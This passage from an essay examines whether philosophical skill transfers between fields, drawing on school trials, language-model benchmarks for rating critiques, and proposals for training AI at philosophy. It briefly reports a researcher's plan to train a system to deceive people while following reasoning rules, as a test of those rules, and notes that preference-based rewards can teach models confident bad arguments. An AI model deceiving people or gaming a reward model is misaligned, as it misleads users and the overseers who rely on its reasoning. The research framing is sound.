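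Gorard and colleagues then ran a much larger trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that tests teaching methods. They randomly assigned 22 primary schools to start the lessons in 2013 and 26 to wait. Most schools held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson. The researchers followed 1,529 pupils until the national tests at the end of primary school. Pupils in the philosophy schools progressed more than those in the waiting schools, by 0.12 standard deviations in reading and 0.10 in maths, which the researchers describe as about two extra months of learning. The lessons made little difference to writing. Among poorer pupils eligible for free school meals, the gain in reading was 0.29. On a separate test of reasoning, the overall gain was only 0.07, and the poorer pupils gained nothing.

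These effects look weaker on closer examination. By chance, the philosophy pupils had started 0.16 standard deviations behind in reading, and they finished 0.04 behind. The researchers counted the whole narrowing of the gap as progress. But a group that scores low on one test will tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever its teachers do. The published figures imply that the earlier and later reading scores correlated at about 0.6, so the gap should have shrunk to roughly

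0.16 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

without any philosophy. On this rough calculation, only about half the gain in reading remains for philosophy to explain.

What remains could easily be luck. According to Camden, in *EEF defends philosophy report*, critics complained that the researchers had not published a test of statistical significance. The foundation replied that it had rated the findings as only moderately secure, at three out of five. A rough calculation supports the critics. The researchers assigned whole schools, and pupils at the same school resemble each other. In planning the trial they assumed, in effect, that a fifth of the variation in scores lay between schools. If so, the 32 or so pupils tested at each school carry about as much information as

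32 / (1 + 31 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4

unrelated pupils. The standard error of the effect would then be about 0.14, which is more than the effect itself. Progress may differ less between schools than raw scores do, which would make the estimate more precise, but chance was a serious possibility.

The foundation paid for a larger trial. Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools that introduced the lessons with 123 that did not. The trial included 3,601 pupils, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021). The researchers found no evidence that the lessons improved reading or maths, either for the whole group or for poorer pupils. The foundation rated the security of the trial's findings five out of five.

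The larger trial could have missed a real effect because many schools did not teach the lessons properly. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial* reports that after two years 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level, and that six of these had not run it at all. If the lessons had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations in the other 40 schools and none in these 35, the average would be 0.12 × 40/75, or about 0.06, which even a large trial could miss. Still, the trial tested the lessons as ordinary schools would use them, and the smaller trial had given little reason to believe the effect was 0.12.

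Teachers thought the programme worked very well, and 93% of those who took part in the larger trial felt that pupils had become better at expressing their views clearly. The pupils' own survey answers were no different from those of pupils in other schools, though the survey asked only whether they were good at explaining their ideas and whether they could work with someone who disagreed. The teachers may have noticed an improvement that didn't show up in the answers to those two questions. But they had also put a lot of effort into the lessons and may have seen what they hoped to see, so researchers need outcomes that don't depend on the opinion of anyone who knows which pupils had the training.

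Both trials tested far transfer by measuring whether talking about fairness in philosophy lessons improved children's reading comprehension and arithmetic. Together they give no good reason to think it did. As one teacher of philosophy to children points out in a comment on Daily Nous' article, lessons at that age contain hardly any maths or demanding reading, so they had little in common with the tests. The negative result therefore doesn't contradict the results for philosophy majors, who read difficult texts for four years and then took tests on reading and argument.

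Neither trial measured whether the children became better at philosophy, or whether discussing bullying made them better at discussing truth. Emma Worley of The Philosophy Foundation, an educational charity, describes a small study in the same discussion that examined children's philosophical reasoning. Over 12 weeks, classes that had philosophical discussions increased their successful use of certain thinking skills by 26%. In classes where the teacher also explicitly taught those skills, the increase was 63%. The study had no group without philosophy, and the researchers counted the skills only during philosophical discussions, so it doesn't show that the skills transfer out of philosophy or between its fields. It does suggest that a teacher who wants pupils to use a skill should name it and point out where it applies.

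### An experiment between fields

None of these studies trained people in one field of philosophy and tested them in another, though such an experiment would not be hard to design. The Polish study of undergraduates covered several subfields, but it examined students' verdicts on cases, not their reasoning.

Prinzing and Vazquez point out that few students would let their major be chosen at random. Random assignment is more practical for a single course, because popular courses often have more applicants than places. Universities could offer a seminar in ethics and one in epistemology, invite students to apply for both, and fill the places by lottery. They should also randomly assign some applicants to a course on weighing evidence in medicine and law, with no philosophy in it, and others to an active control group that takes an equally demanding course with little argument in it, such as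 a new language.

Before and after the term, every student would write short essays on problems in ethics, epistemology and decision theory. The problems should be new to all the courses, or the ethics students would gain marks for knowing what Foot and Thomson said. Each field would have its own graders, who would not know which course a student had taken. Removing names would not be enough, because a student who has just taken an epistemology seminar will write "justified" where others write "reasonable", but an editor could replace such words. To test whether the blinding worked, the researchers could ask graders to guess each writer's course and check whether they did better than chance.

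The decision theory essays would be the most informative, because none of the students would have studied that subject. If training strengthens a general philosophical ability, students from both philosophy seminars should write better decision theory essays than everyone else. If philosophy needs only ordinary reasoning, students from the course on evidence should do about as well as the philosophy students. If philosophers have mostly separate skills, none of the courses should help much with decision theory, and the ethics and epistemology students should each improve mainly in their own field. The epistemology students might still do slightly better on decision theory than the rest, because they would have learned something about probability, which is also used there. If they did better but the ethics students did not, that would suggest this kind of overlap.

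The experiment would need many students. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires about 16/d² people in each group. Suppose that a seminar raises ability in an untaught field by 0.3 standard deviations. If the essay marks have a reliability of 0.6, the observed effect shrinks to 0.3 × √0.6, or about 0.23, so each course would need about 300 students. Adjusting for marks on essays from the start of the term would reduce that number by 36%, to about 190, if those marks correlated at 0.6 with the later ones. Four courses would then need about 760 students, or about 50 seminars of the size that Cullen and colleagues taught. That is too many for one department, but twenty departments could teach them in two or three years.

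If the ethics students were no better at decision theory after one term, the slower effects that the mutualism model allows could still appear later, so the researchers should ask the same students for another set of essays when they graduate. The students would have chosen other courses by then, but the original lottery would still make the four groups comparable.

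## What language models show

Training experiments are easier to run on language models, the programs behind chatbots, than on people. Testing whether training in ethics makes people better at decision theory would take hundreds of students and several years. With a language model, a researcher can make two copies, train one on mathematics, leave the other alone, and compare them the same week. If philosophy needs only ordinary reasoning, models should improve at it as they improve at mathematics and science, but their progress in philosophy could lag if it needs a distinct capacity or a set of separate skills.

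### A test without an answer key

The dataset that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 relies on human ratings, whereas most tests of language models have correct answers. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and students' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, 946 of them by Emery Cooper. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

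Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique succeeds against those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, a critique that fully refutes a claim carrying a quarter of the argument's weight scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, which can be high even if the critique doesn't weaken the position. The other scores are for clarity, dead weight (how much of the text contributes nothing), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so a critique of the view that the mind is not physical gets no credit there for pointing out that most philosophers reject it.

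One position offers a counterexample to the old claim that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual, but the conclusion is moral.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it would still be true if she were wrong about Bertie. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. That premise implies that if she thinks Bertie ought to do something, he ought to do it. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

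Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". People often make this objection to attempts to get an "ought" from an "is", and it is often right. It fails here because the "ought" is inside a report of someone's belief. The model seems to have repeated a standard objection without noticing this difference. Cooper and colleagues consider the failure fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thinking. They found that including a few worked examples in the prompt helps models avoid some of these failures.

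### How well the models judged

Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its overall ratings with Emery Cooper's for each pair of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the model ranks the pair in the same order as she did, and the difference between her two scores if it reverses them. For example, reversing critiques she rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a penalty of only 0.02. The model's error is the average penalty over 856 pairs.

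Random ratings produced an error of 0.173. This should be about half the worst possible error, which is therefore roughly 0.346. The last column below shows each error as a fraction of that estimated maximum.

| Model | Error | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
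| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

Each error score is uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be explained that way. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. The ranking also roughly matched other rankings of how capable the models are. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because companies train models to please users, which can spoil their judgment, and because safety training could make them worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

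The ordinary-reasoning view predicts this, but so does the view that a general capacity for philosophy grows along with everything else. The evidence is also weaker than it seems, because a model can do well on this test without following the arguments. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model that only favoured long critiques in a human style would easily beat random ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that too few positions have both good and bad critiques.

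Agreement among the human raters limits how well any model could do. On a different measure, which averages the differences across the rating dimensions, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the 209 critiques they had both rated, and GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters differed from her by 0.151 and 0.159. The raters also separately rated all or some of a common set of 52 critiques, then met for seven or eight hours to discuss the results. Their initial ratings differed from the final average by between 0.081 and 0.127, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The best model of 2025 was therefore worse than the human raters, but not by much. Some of the final agreement may reflect a wish to agree among colleagues, although they were told to change a rating only for a reason.

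Cooper and colleagues report no separate scores for ethics, decision theory or any other subject, though such scores would best distinguish the three views. They tagged many items by topic, so someone with access to the data could calculate the scores, but the results would be imprecise. If the 255 positions used for ranking models were divided evenly among six subjects, GPT-5's margin of error for each subject would be √6 times larger, about 0.04 instead of about 0.016. The distance between GPT-5 and random ratings is only 0.093. Subject scores would therefore show if a model was excellent at ethics and hopeless at decision theory, but not if it was merely better at ethics.

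### Reasoning switched on and off

Many models can work through a problem in a long private draft before they answer, a feature companies call "reasoning" or "thinking". Cooper and colleagues tested ten models with and without it. For each of the last four models in the table, they compared two separately trained versions.

| Model | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
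| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium (Magistral with reasoning) | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small (Magistral with reasoning) | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Reasoning helped six of the ten and hurt three, and on average it reduced the error by only about 0.001. This surprised Cooper and colleagues, who believe longer reasoning can improve scores, so they guessed that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to conceptual questions.

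The comparison is a poor test of that guess. Every model was instructed to think step by step, so the models without reasoning also wrote out some reasoning before giving a score. In the first six rows, switching reasoning off does not undo any training, so if practice at mathematics had made Opus 4.1 more careful in general, it might be more careful in both columns.

The ranking of models contains some evidence that training in reasoning helps with philosophy. OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025. The first two, which it trained to reason, had errors of 0.094 and 0.104, while GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.127. The three models probably differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the training made the difference. But if such training is useless for philosophy, something else must explain why o4-mini, a small model, beat GPT-4.1.

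### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from August 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of better models. Current models may therefore be capable of higher scores than those above.

Even in the older data, philosophical judgment did not obviously lag behind mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated trends for language models released up to the end of 2025. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 34 percentage points a year, compared with 9 points for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that Cooper and colleagues tested, which are a year apart, the loss fell from 42% to 23% of the maximum possible. Guessing would lose 50%, so this is a large improvement for one year. The scales are too different for an exact comparison,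 and philosophical judgment may have improved alongside mathematics without improving because of it.

Members of the same team have since built larger tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, a group at Redwood Research has expanded the dataset to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. The new score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 error rates. One advantage is that a model isn't penalised for being uniformly too generous, since adding 0.2 to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged.

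Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a companion test of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. They concern situations like Newcomb's boxes and the psychological twins, in which somebody accurately predicts what a model will do or the model deals with a near copy of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Cooper checked them all. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as which decision theory it favours. The researchers score these separately from ability, which avoids the mistake of marking people on whether they take one box or two. Because each of the 407 questions needs a correct answer, they can cover only the parts of decision theory where somebody can check the answer. If the same models took both tests, researchers could see whether those that are best at decision theory are also best at judging arguments about other subjects.

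All of this concerns evaluating answers or choosing between them. Dai expected evaluating arguments to be easier to imitate than proposing them, and *The Counterexample Game* (2026) reports an experiment on proposing. Language models took turns defining concepts, finding counterexamples and repairing the definitions, a method that philosophers have used to make progress over long periods. As the models continued, their definitions became longer and less natural, and began to go round in circles.

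This resembles the overfitting that Williamson complains about. Adding a clause for each new counterexample is easy, but a good philosopher eventually suspects that the whole approach is wrong and starts again. Some of the human literature on Gettier cases also consists of definitions that grew longer with every objection. If models are much better at judging critiques than at repairing definitions, the important divisions in philosophical competence may be between steps like these rather than between fields.

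Another step is applying a principle someone else has supplied. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that most tests of moral reasoning in models measure what a model values. They built a small test of whether twelve leading models can take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation, and lay out the steps to a verdict. Two models that disagree about the trolley problem could both do this well. A person who scored highly on such a test might still be poor at choosing the principle, the step on which Foot and Thomson disagreed.

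### The philosophy of judges

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on the philosophy of law. They collected United States Supreme Court opinions and had three people with legal training answer fourteen questions about the outlook behind 220 of them. One question was whether the opinion leans towards natural law, which ties the validity of law to morality, or legal positivism, which does not. Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. The leading models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and models agreed with the annotators most on the questions where the annotators agreed most with each other.

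Zheng and colleagues then tested whether models could use this kind of information. They gave each model the facts of a case, the main legal question, and a profile of a judge based on earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. The model had to predict how the judge would answer the question. Each case appeared twice, once with a profile of the judge who wrote the Court's opinion and once with a profile of a dissenter who reached the opposite answer, so a model that ignored the profile would be right exactly half the time.

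| Model | Correct predictions with the profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 51.5% |

Within each company's range, the ranking follows general ability. Claude Opus did better than Claude Sonnet, the three GPT-5.6 models came out in order of size, and so did the three Qwen models. The pattern does not hold between companies, since the best result came from a Gemini Flash model, one of Google's cheaper models. Its lead of six percentage points over Opus 5 may be partly luck, because each score rests on 220 predictions and has a standard error of about three points. A believer in separate skills could also argue that Google's training happened to suit this task.

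The models were also much better at predicting judges on the winning side. They were right about 83% of the judges who wrote the Court's opinions and 41% of the dissenters. Without any profile, they had sided with the Court 91% of the time. Perhaps they found the winning side's position more reasonable. They may also have known how the cases ended, since the Court decided all of them between 2005 and June 2025 and people have written about them at length. If so, the models had to set aside a remembered ruling to use the profile, and those that did badly may have failed at this rather than at legal philosophy.

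Neither task tests whether a model can argue well about the nature of law. A historian of ideas might be excellent at identifying positivists but have nothing to say about whether positivism is true.

### One factor across many benchmarks

Researchers have far more data on language models' general abilities than on their philosophical competence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, as psychologists compare people, using scores from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

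One of the 12 scores combined multiple-choice questions on philosophy, business ethics and international law. It correlated at 0.98 with a score for medical subjects, and at 0.99 with a mixture of computer security, marketing and general facts. Its correlations with the tests of mathematical knowledge and skill were lower, from 0.55 to 0.84. Controlling for the mathematics test that correlated most strongly with it still leaves a correlation between philosophy and medicine of

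(0.98 − 0.84 × 0.86) / √((1 − 0.84²)(1 − 0.86²)) ≈ 0.93.

These questions mostly measure what a model has absorbed from its training text, and a model that has absorbed more about ethics will usually have absorbed more about genetics too. It would therefore be odd to conclude that philosophers and doctors rely on the same special capacity. The result concerns knowledge of what philosophers have said and provides very little evidence about philosophical competence.

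Language models' scores on different tests correlate partly because larger and newer models do nearly everything better. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Krakauer examined the effect of release dates among 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and still accounted for 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time, so release dates explain part of the common factor but not most of it.

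Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, 80% over the following six months, and 64% once reasoning models arrived. Apparently, some models were becoming good at long chains of reasoning while others were mainly good at recall. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models. With four models, scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if there is no common ability. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm the change.

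Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, 0.68, between benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will correlate highly for that reason alone. It also combines 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability, but a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be very good in its own domain.

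Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the common dimension accounted for about half the variation. Skill at carrying out long tasks on a computer raised a model's score on a smaller dimension, while skill with images and advanced mathematics lowered it. Anthropic's Claude models scored highly on this smaller dimension. The post considers two explanations for the common dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers pay for work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

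Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds. Thomson's overlapping bonds raise the same difficulty for human intelligence, but language models have company budgets as an additional common cause. The post takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have found one, two and three, mainly because they tested different models and used benchmarks that covered too few kinds of task.

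The post suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. Rating critiques of philosophical arguments is a reasonable candidate, since companies have had little reason to train models to do it. The 2025 ranking suggests that the correlation is fairly strong. This is some evidence for a deep world, but companies do train models to write essays, find errors and criticise drafts, so judging arguments may be less unusual than it looks.

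### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested by experiment whether learning mathematics makes a model better at anything else, a question that correlations cannot answer. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematical problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by attempting the problems itself and receiving a reward whenever its final answer was correct (reinforcement learning). This training included no problems from other subjects.

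| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in every category tested. Imitation improved mathematics almost as much, but it lowered programming scores and more than halved scores on tasks such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 20 publicly available reasoning models of different sizes and designs. The training method seems to matter more than the choice of mathematics as the subject.

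The paper measures transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. For training by reinforcement, this comes to about 80% on the four other reasoning tests. Most of that comes from the planning test, on which the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Recalculated from the published scores without the planning test, the figure falls to about 15%. Training by imitation raised the planning score just as much, which suggests that the original model often failed to present its answers properly and that either kind of training corrected this. The gains in science and programming are more convincing, and the gain in medicine is small.

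Huan and colleagues also investigated why reinforcement does less harm than imitation. Reinforcement changed the model's internal representations less, so the model kept more of its earlier abilities. The words whose use it changed most were largely logical ones, such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation changed the use of many words unrelated to the task. This fits the ordinary-reasoning view quite well. A model that has learned to stop, write "but" and check its last step has learned something that could help with the stopped clock as well as with algebra, but the experiment did not test this because it included no philosophy.

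Every test in the experiment has answers that a program can check. Cooper and colleagues guessed that training stops helping where there are no such answers, so both teams could be right. A direct test would be to compare the models' performance on the dataset of rated arguments before and after the mathematical training. The appendix to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a before-and-after comparison for a different kind of training, using 747 critiques from the dataset.

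The same appendix shows how a limit on answer length could distort such a comparison. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, one family of models almost always finished, but most answers from another model stopped in the middle of the reasoning. The researchers reran that model on fewer critiques with a limit four times as high. Training in mathematics tends to make models write longer drafts, so under a tight limit, a model could score worse in philosophy after such training only because its answers were cut off.

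### What models cannot reveal about people

Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes many discussions of philosophical puzzles about boxes, coins and trolleys. A model that distinguishes causing an outcome from being evidence of it in Newcomb's problem may be repeating Nozick's critics, and one that handles a new variation may have met something similar in a student's blog. Researchers who test people can ask whether they have seen a puzzle before, as Byrd did with the bat-and-ball problem. Often nobody knows whether a model has seen a puzzle, because companies rarely publish their training data.

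Forty models are also not forty independent subjects, because they learn from shared text. If that text contains good discussions of both ethics and decision theory, every model that learns from it well will improve at both, even if the two abilities have nothing in common inside the model. Krakauer adds that companies design their models to do well on known benchmarks. Schools similarly teach children every subject on the timetable. But children also differ in their genes, homes and interests, so psychologists can study differences that no one planned.

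A split between abilities in models would be easier to interpret than a correlation, but it would still be weak evidence about people. If a model's mathematics score doubled and its judgment of philosophical arguments did not improve, this would show that a system can have one ability without the other. The two could still be connected in people, because a child who learns mathematics also learns to concentrate, admit mistakes and follow what a teacher means, and the model may have learned none of these. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without understanding language, but this does not show that the two abilities are unrelated in children.

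Carlsmith suggests that ethics depends on peculiarly human habits of reflection. Tests of people cannot reveal habits that everyone shares, and language models offer only a limited test because they may have learned these habits from the billions of pages of human argument in their training data. Poor performance at ethics despite this training would make the suggestion more plausible, but good performance could mean either that ethics needs only ordinary reasoning or that the models had learned the habits from us.

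## What each answer implies for training AI

A developer who wants an AI system to be good at philosophy can train it on concrete problems in particular fields, or aim at something more general, such as good judgment, and expect competence in each field to follow. The better choice depends largely on how much a system trained on some fields improves in the others.

### What transfer is worth

Suppose a developer divides philosophy into n fields and trains a system on k of them. The training adds g points to the system's score in each of those fields, and a fraction t of that in each of the others. The average gain across all the fields is

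g[k + t(n − k)] / n.

If the developer trains on four of ten fields and g is 20 points, the average gain is 17.6 points when t is 0.8 and 9.2 points when t is 0.1. The table gives the average gain for other numbers of fields.

| Fields trained on, out of ten | Average gain if t = 0.8 | Average gain if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 18.8 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

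When t is 0.8, training on one field gives more than four fifths of the benefit of training on all ten, and each further field adds only 0.4 points. When t is 0.1, each further field adds 1.8 points.

A general method, such as training the system to look for reasons against its own view, would beat training on four fields if it cost the same and added more than 17.6 points in every field in the first case, or more than 9.2 in the second. A method that added 12 points everywhere would win whenever t was below

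(12 × 10/20 − 4) / 6 = 1/3.

If philosophers have separate skills, general methods will probably add little, even though t would be low. General methods are most promising if a general ability exists but practice on set problems doesn't improve it much, as when a tutor teaches pupils only how to pass one exam.

Averages can also be misleading. When t is 0.1, training on four fields adds only 2 points in each of the other six. A general method that added 9 points everywhere would have a slightly lower average but would be much better in those six fields. A developer who can't predict which problems the system will be given should probably prefer the general method.

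The formula assumes that every field helps every other equally, which is unlikely. Training in decision theory might help with the theory of knowledge, because both use probability, and do nothing for ethics. The fraction t can be negative, since Huan and colleagues found that imitating worked solutions in mathematics made a model worse at programming. Nobody seems to have measured t between fields of philosophy.

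### What developers can reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most research on rewarding systems for correct answers stays within domains where answers can be checked. For open-ended requests, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and reward the system for answers that model rates highly. If people prefer confident bad arguments to hesitant good ones, the system will learn to produce confident bad arguments.

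*RLPR* (2025) proposes a way to reward answers in fields where no program can reliably check them. Someone writes a reference answer to each question, and the reward depends on the probability the system assigns to that answer after its own reasoning. This is useful when people can phrase a correct answer in many ways, as in much of chemistry. It is less useful for Newcomb's problem, which has no agreed answer. A developer could write reference answers to smaller questions, such as which premise an objection attacks. But this would train the system mainly on the checkable parts of philosophy, which may not make it better at the rest.

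Suppose a company can afford to have philosophers grade 10,000 essays. If there is one general capacity, the company should spend the money on the field where graders agree most. If there are many separate skills, it should spread the essays over as many kinds of problem as possible and pay someone to look for kinds it has missed. If philosophy uses only ordinary reasoning, it should train the system on mathematics and science, where marking is cheap, and use the essays only to check that philosophy improves too. Developers already do something close to this. Cooper and colleagues found that switching on a model's reasoning mode barely improved its judgment of arguments, which is a weak reason to doubt that this approach is enough.

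### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using questions with checkable answers to improve how AI systems reason about questions without them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggests writing rules of reasoning in ordinary language and training AI systems to follow them. One such rule is to ask whether an argument would still seem good if it favoured the other political side. Another is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Researchers would measure how each set of rules affects a system's accuracy on the checkable questions, then choose a set that does well and have systems apply it to harder topics, including philosophy.

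Shulman wants the rules to be as few and simple as possible, because a long enough list could contain the answers to the test questions. He would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules are strict enough to prevent deception.

Shulman's best example of a rule that works is that some scientific journals now decide whether to publish a study before the researchers have any results, so the researchers gain nothing by adjusting their analysis afterwards. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat them, but that studies accepted in advance hold up about as well as they should. If he is right, people can identify a good rule by its results without being able to judge each study themselves.

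Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI systems to do philosophy. In his version, developers build several very intelligent systems that differ in their philosophical habits, such as how much weight they give to intuitions and how strongly they prefer simple theories. The developers then trust the philosophy of whichever system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting.

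The plan works only if the habits that lead to truth in verifiable domains also lead to truth in philosophy. That is likely on the ordinary-reasoning view and fairly likely if there is a general capacity that also covers science. If philosophers rely on separate skills, a system's record in chemistry is weak evidence that it is good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog himself worries that success in verifiable domains may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. A system strongly biased toward simple theories might conclude that people should always save the greater number, and dismiss the usual verdicts on the judge, surgeon and footbridge cases as noise. Many moral philosophers consider those verdicts the best evidence against that principle.

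The plan also gives no guidance about habits that don't affect performance in verifiable domains. Two systems might predict elections and drug trials equally well, even though one gives great weight to verdicts about particular moral cases and the other gives them almost none. They will disagree about Thomson's loop version of the trolley problem, but their prediction records give a developer no reason to choose one over the other.

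A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay, commenting on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should adjust for known differences between the two kinds of domain. The reader and Bentham's Bulldog agree that developers should check whether AI systems correctly answer philosophical questions on which people are already confident. The reader also suggests asking whether the systems' basic norms of reasoning are plausible in their own right. This seems sensible, but someone has to judge which norms are plausible and which philosophical answers are already certain. That takes philosophical competence, so the plan can't entirely replace human philosophers.

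When the interviewer asked for a philosophical controversy that AI might resolve, Shulman preferred examples from the past because any current one would offend somebody. Kings once claimed to rule by divine right. People also argued for keeping women out of a profession on the grounds that women did not want to enter it, but if that were true, there would be no need to exclude them. Better reasoning would have exposed both mistakes, because the first depended on a doubtful claim about God's wishes and the second on an absurd argument. The looped track case involves no such claim or obvious fallacy, and everyone agrees on the facts. Shulman's examples therefore suggest that his plan would help with the many moral questions that depend partly on facts and logic, but they are much weaker evidence that it would help with the rest.

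Dai doubts that general intelligence and careful thinking are enough for philosophy. He says people who work in cryptography need both, but most of them don't seem to him to be particularly good philosophers. If he is right, an AI system might do excellent work in verifiable domains and still lack something that philosophers need. But this is only his impression of his colleagues, and some of them may lack interest in philosophy rather than ability.

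### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that doesn't use verifiable domains. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the systems' conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

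This works only if graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people generally can. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work than to do work that good. A commenter on the essay doesn't find this obvious and asks why anyone should believe it.

How much easier it is to grade philosophy than to produce it probably depends on the kind of work. Most readers can see within minutes that Gettier's counterexample succeeds, although few would have thought of it. A new definition of knowledge is harder to assess, because a grader has to search for counterexamples, which takes nearly the same ability as inventing them. A ladder of graders might therefore produce systems that are very good at finding objections long before it produced any that could be trusted with a theory.

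Small errors could also accumulate. If each generation of graders preserved 95% of what was good in the standards of the previous one, then after ten generations about

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

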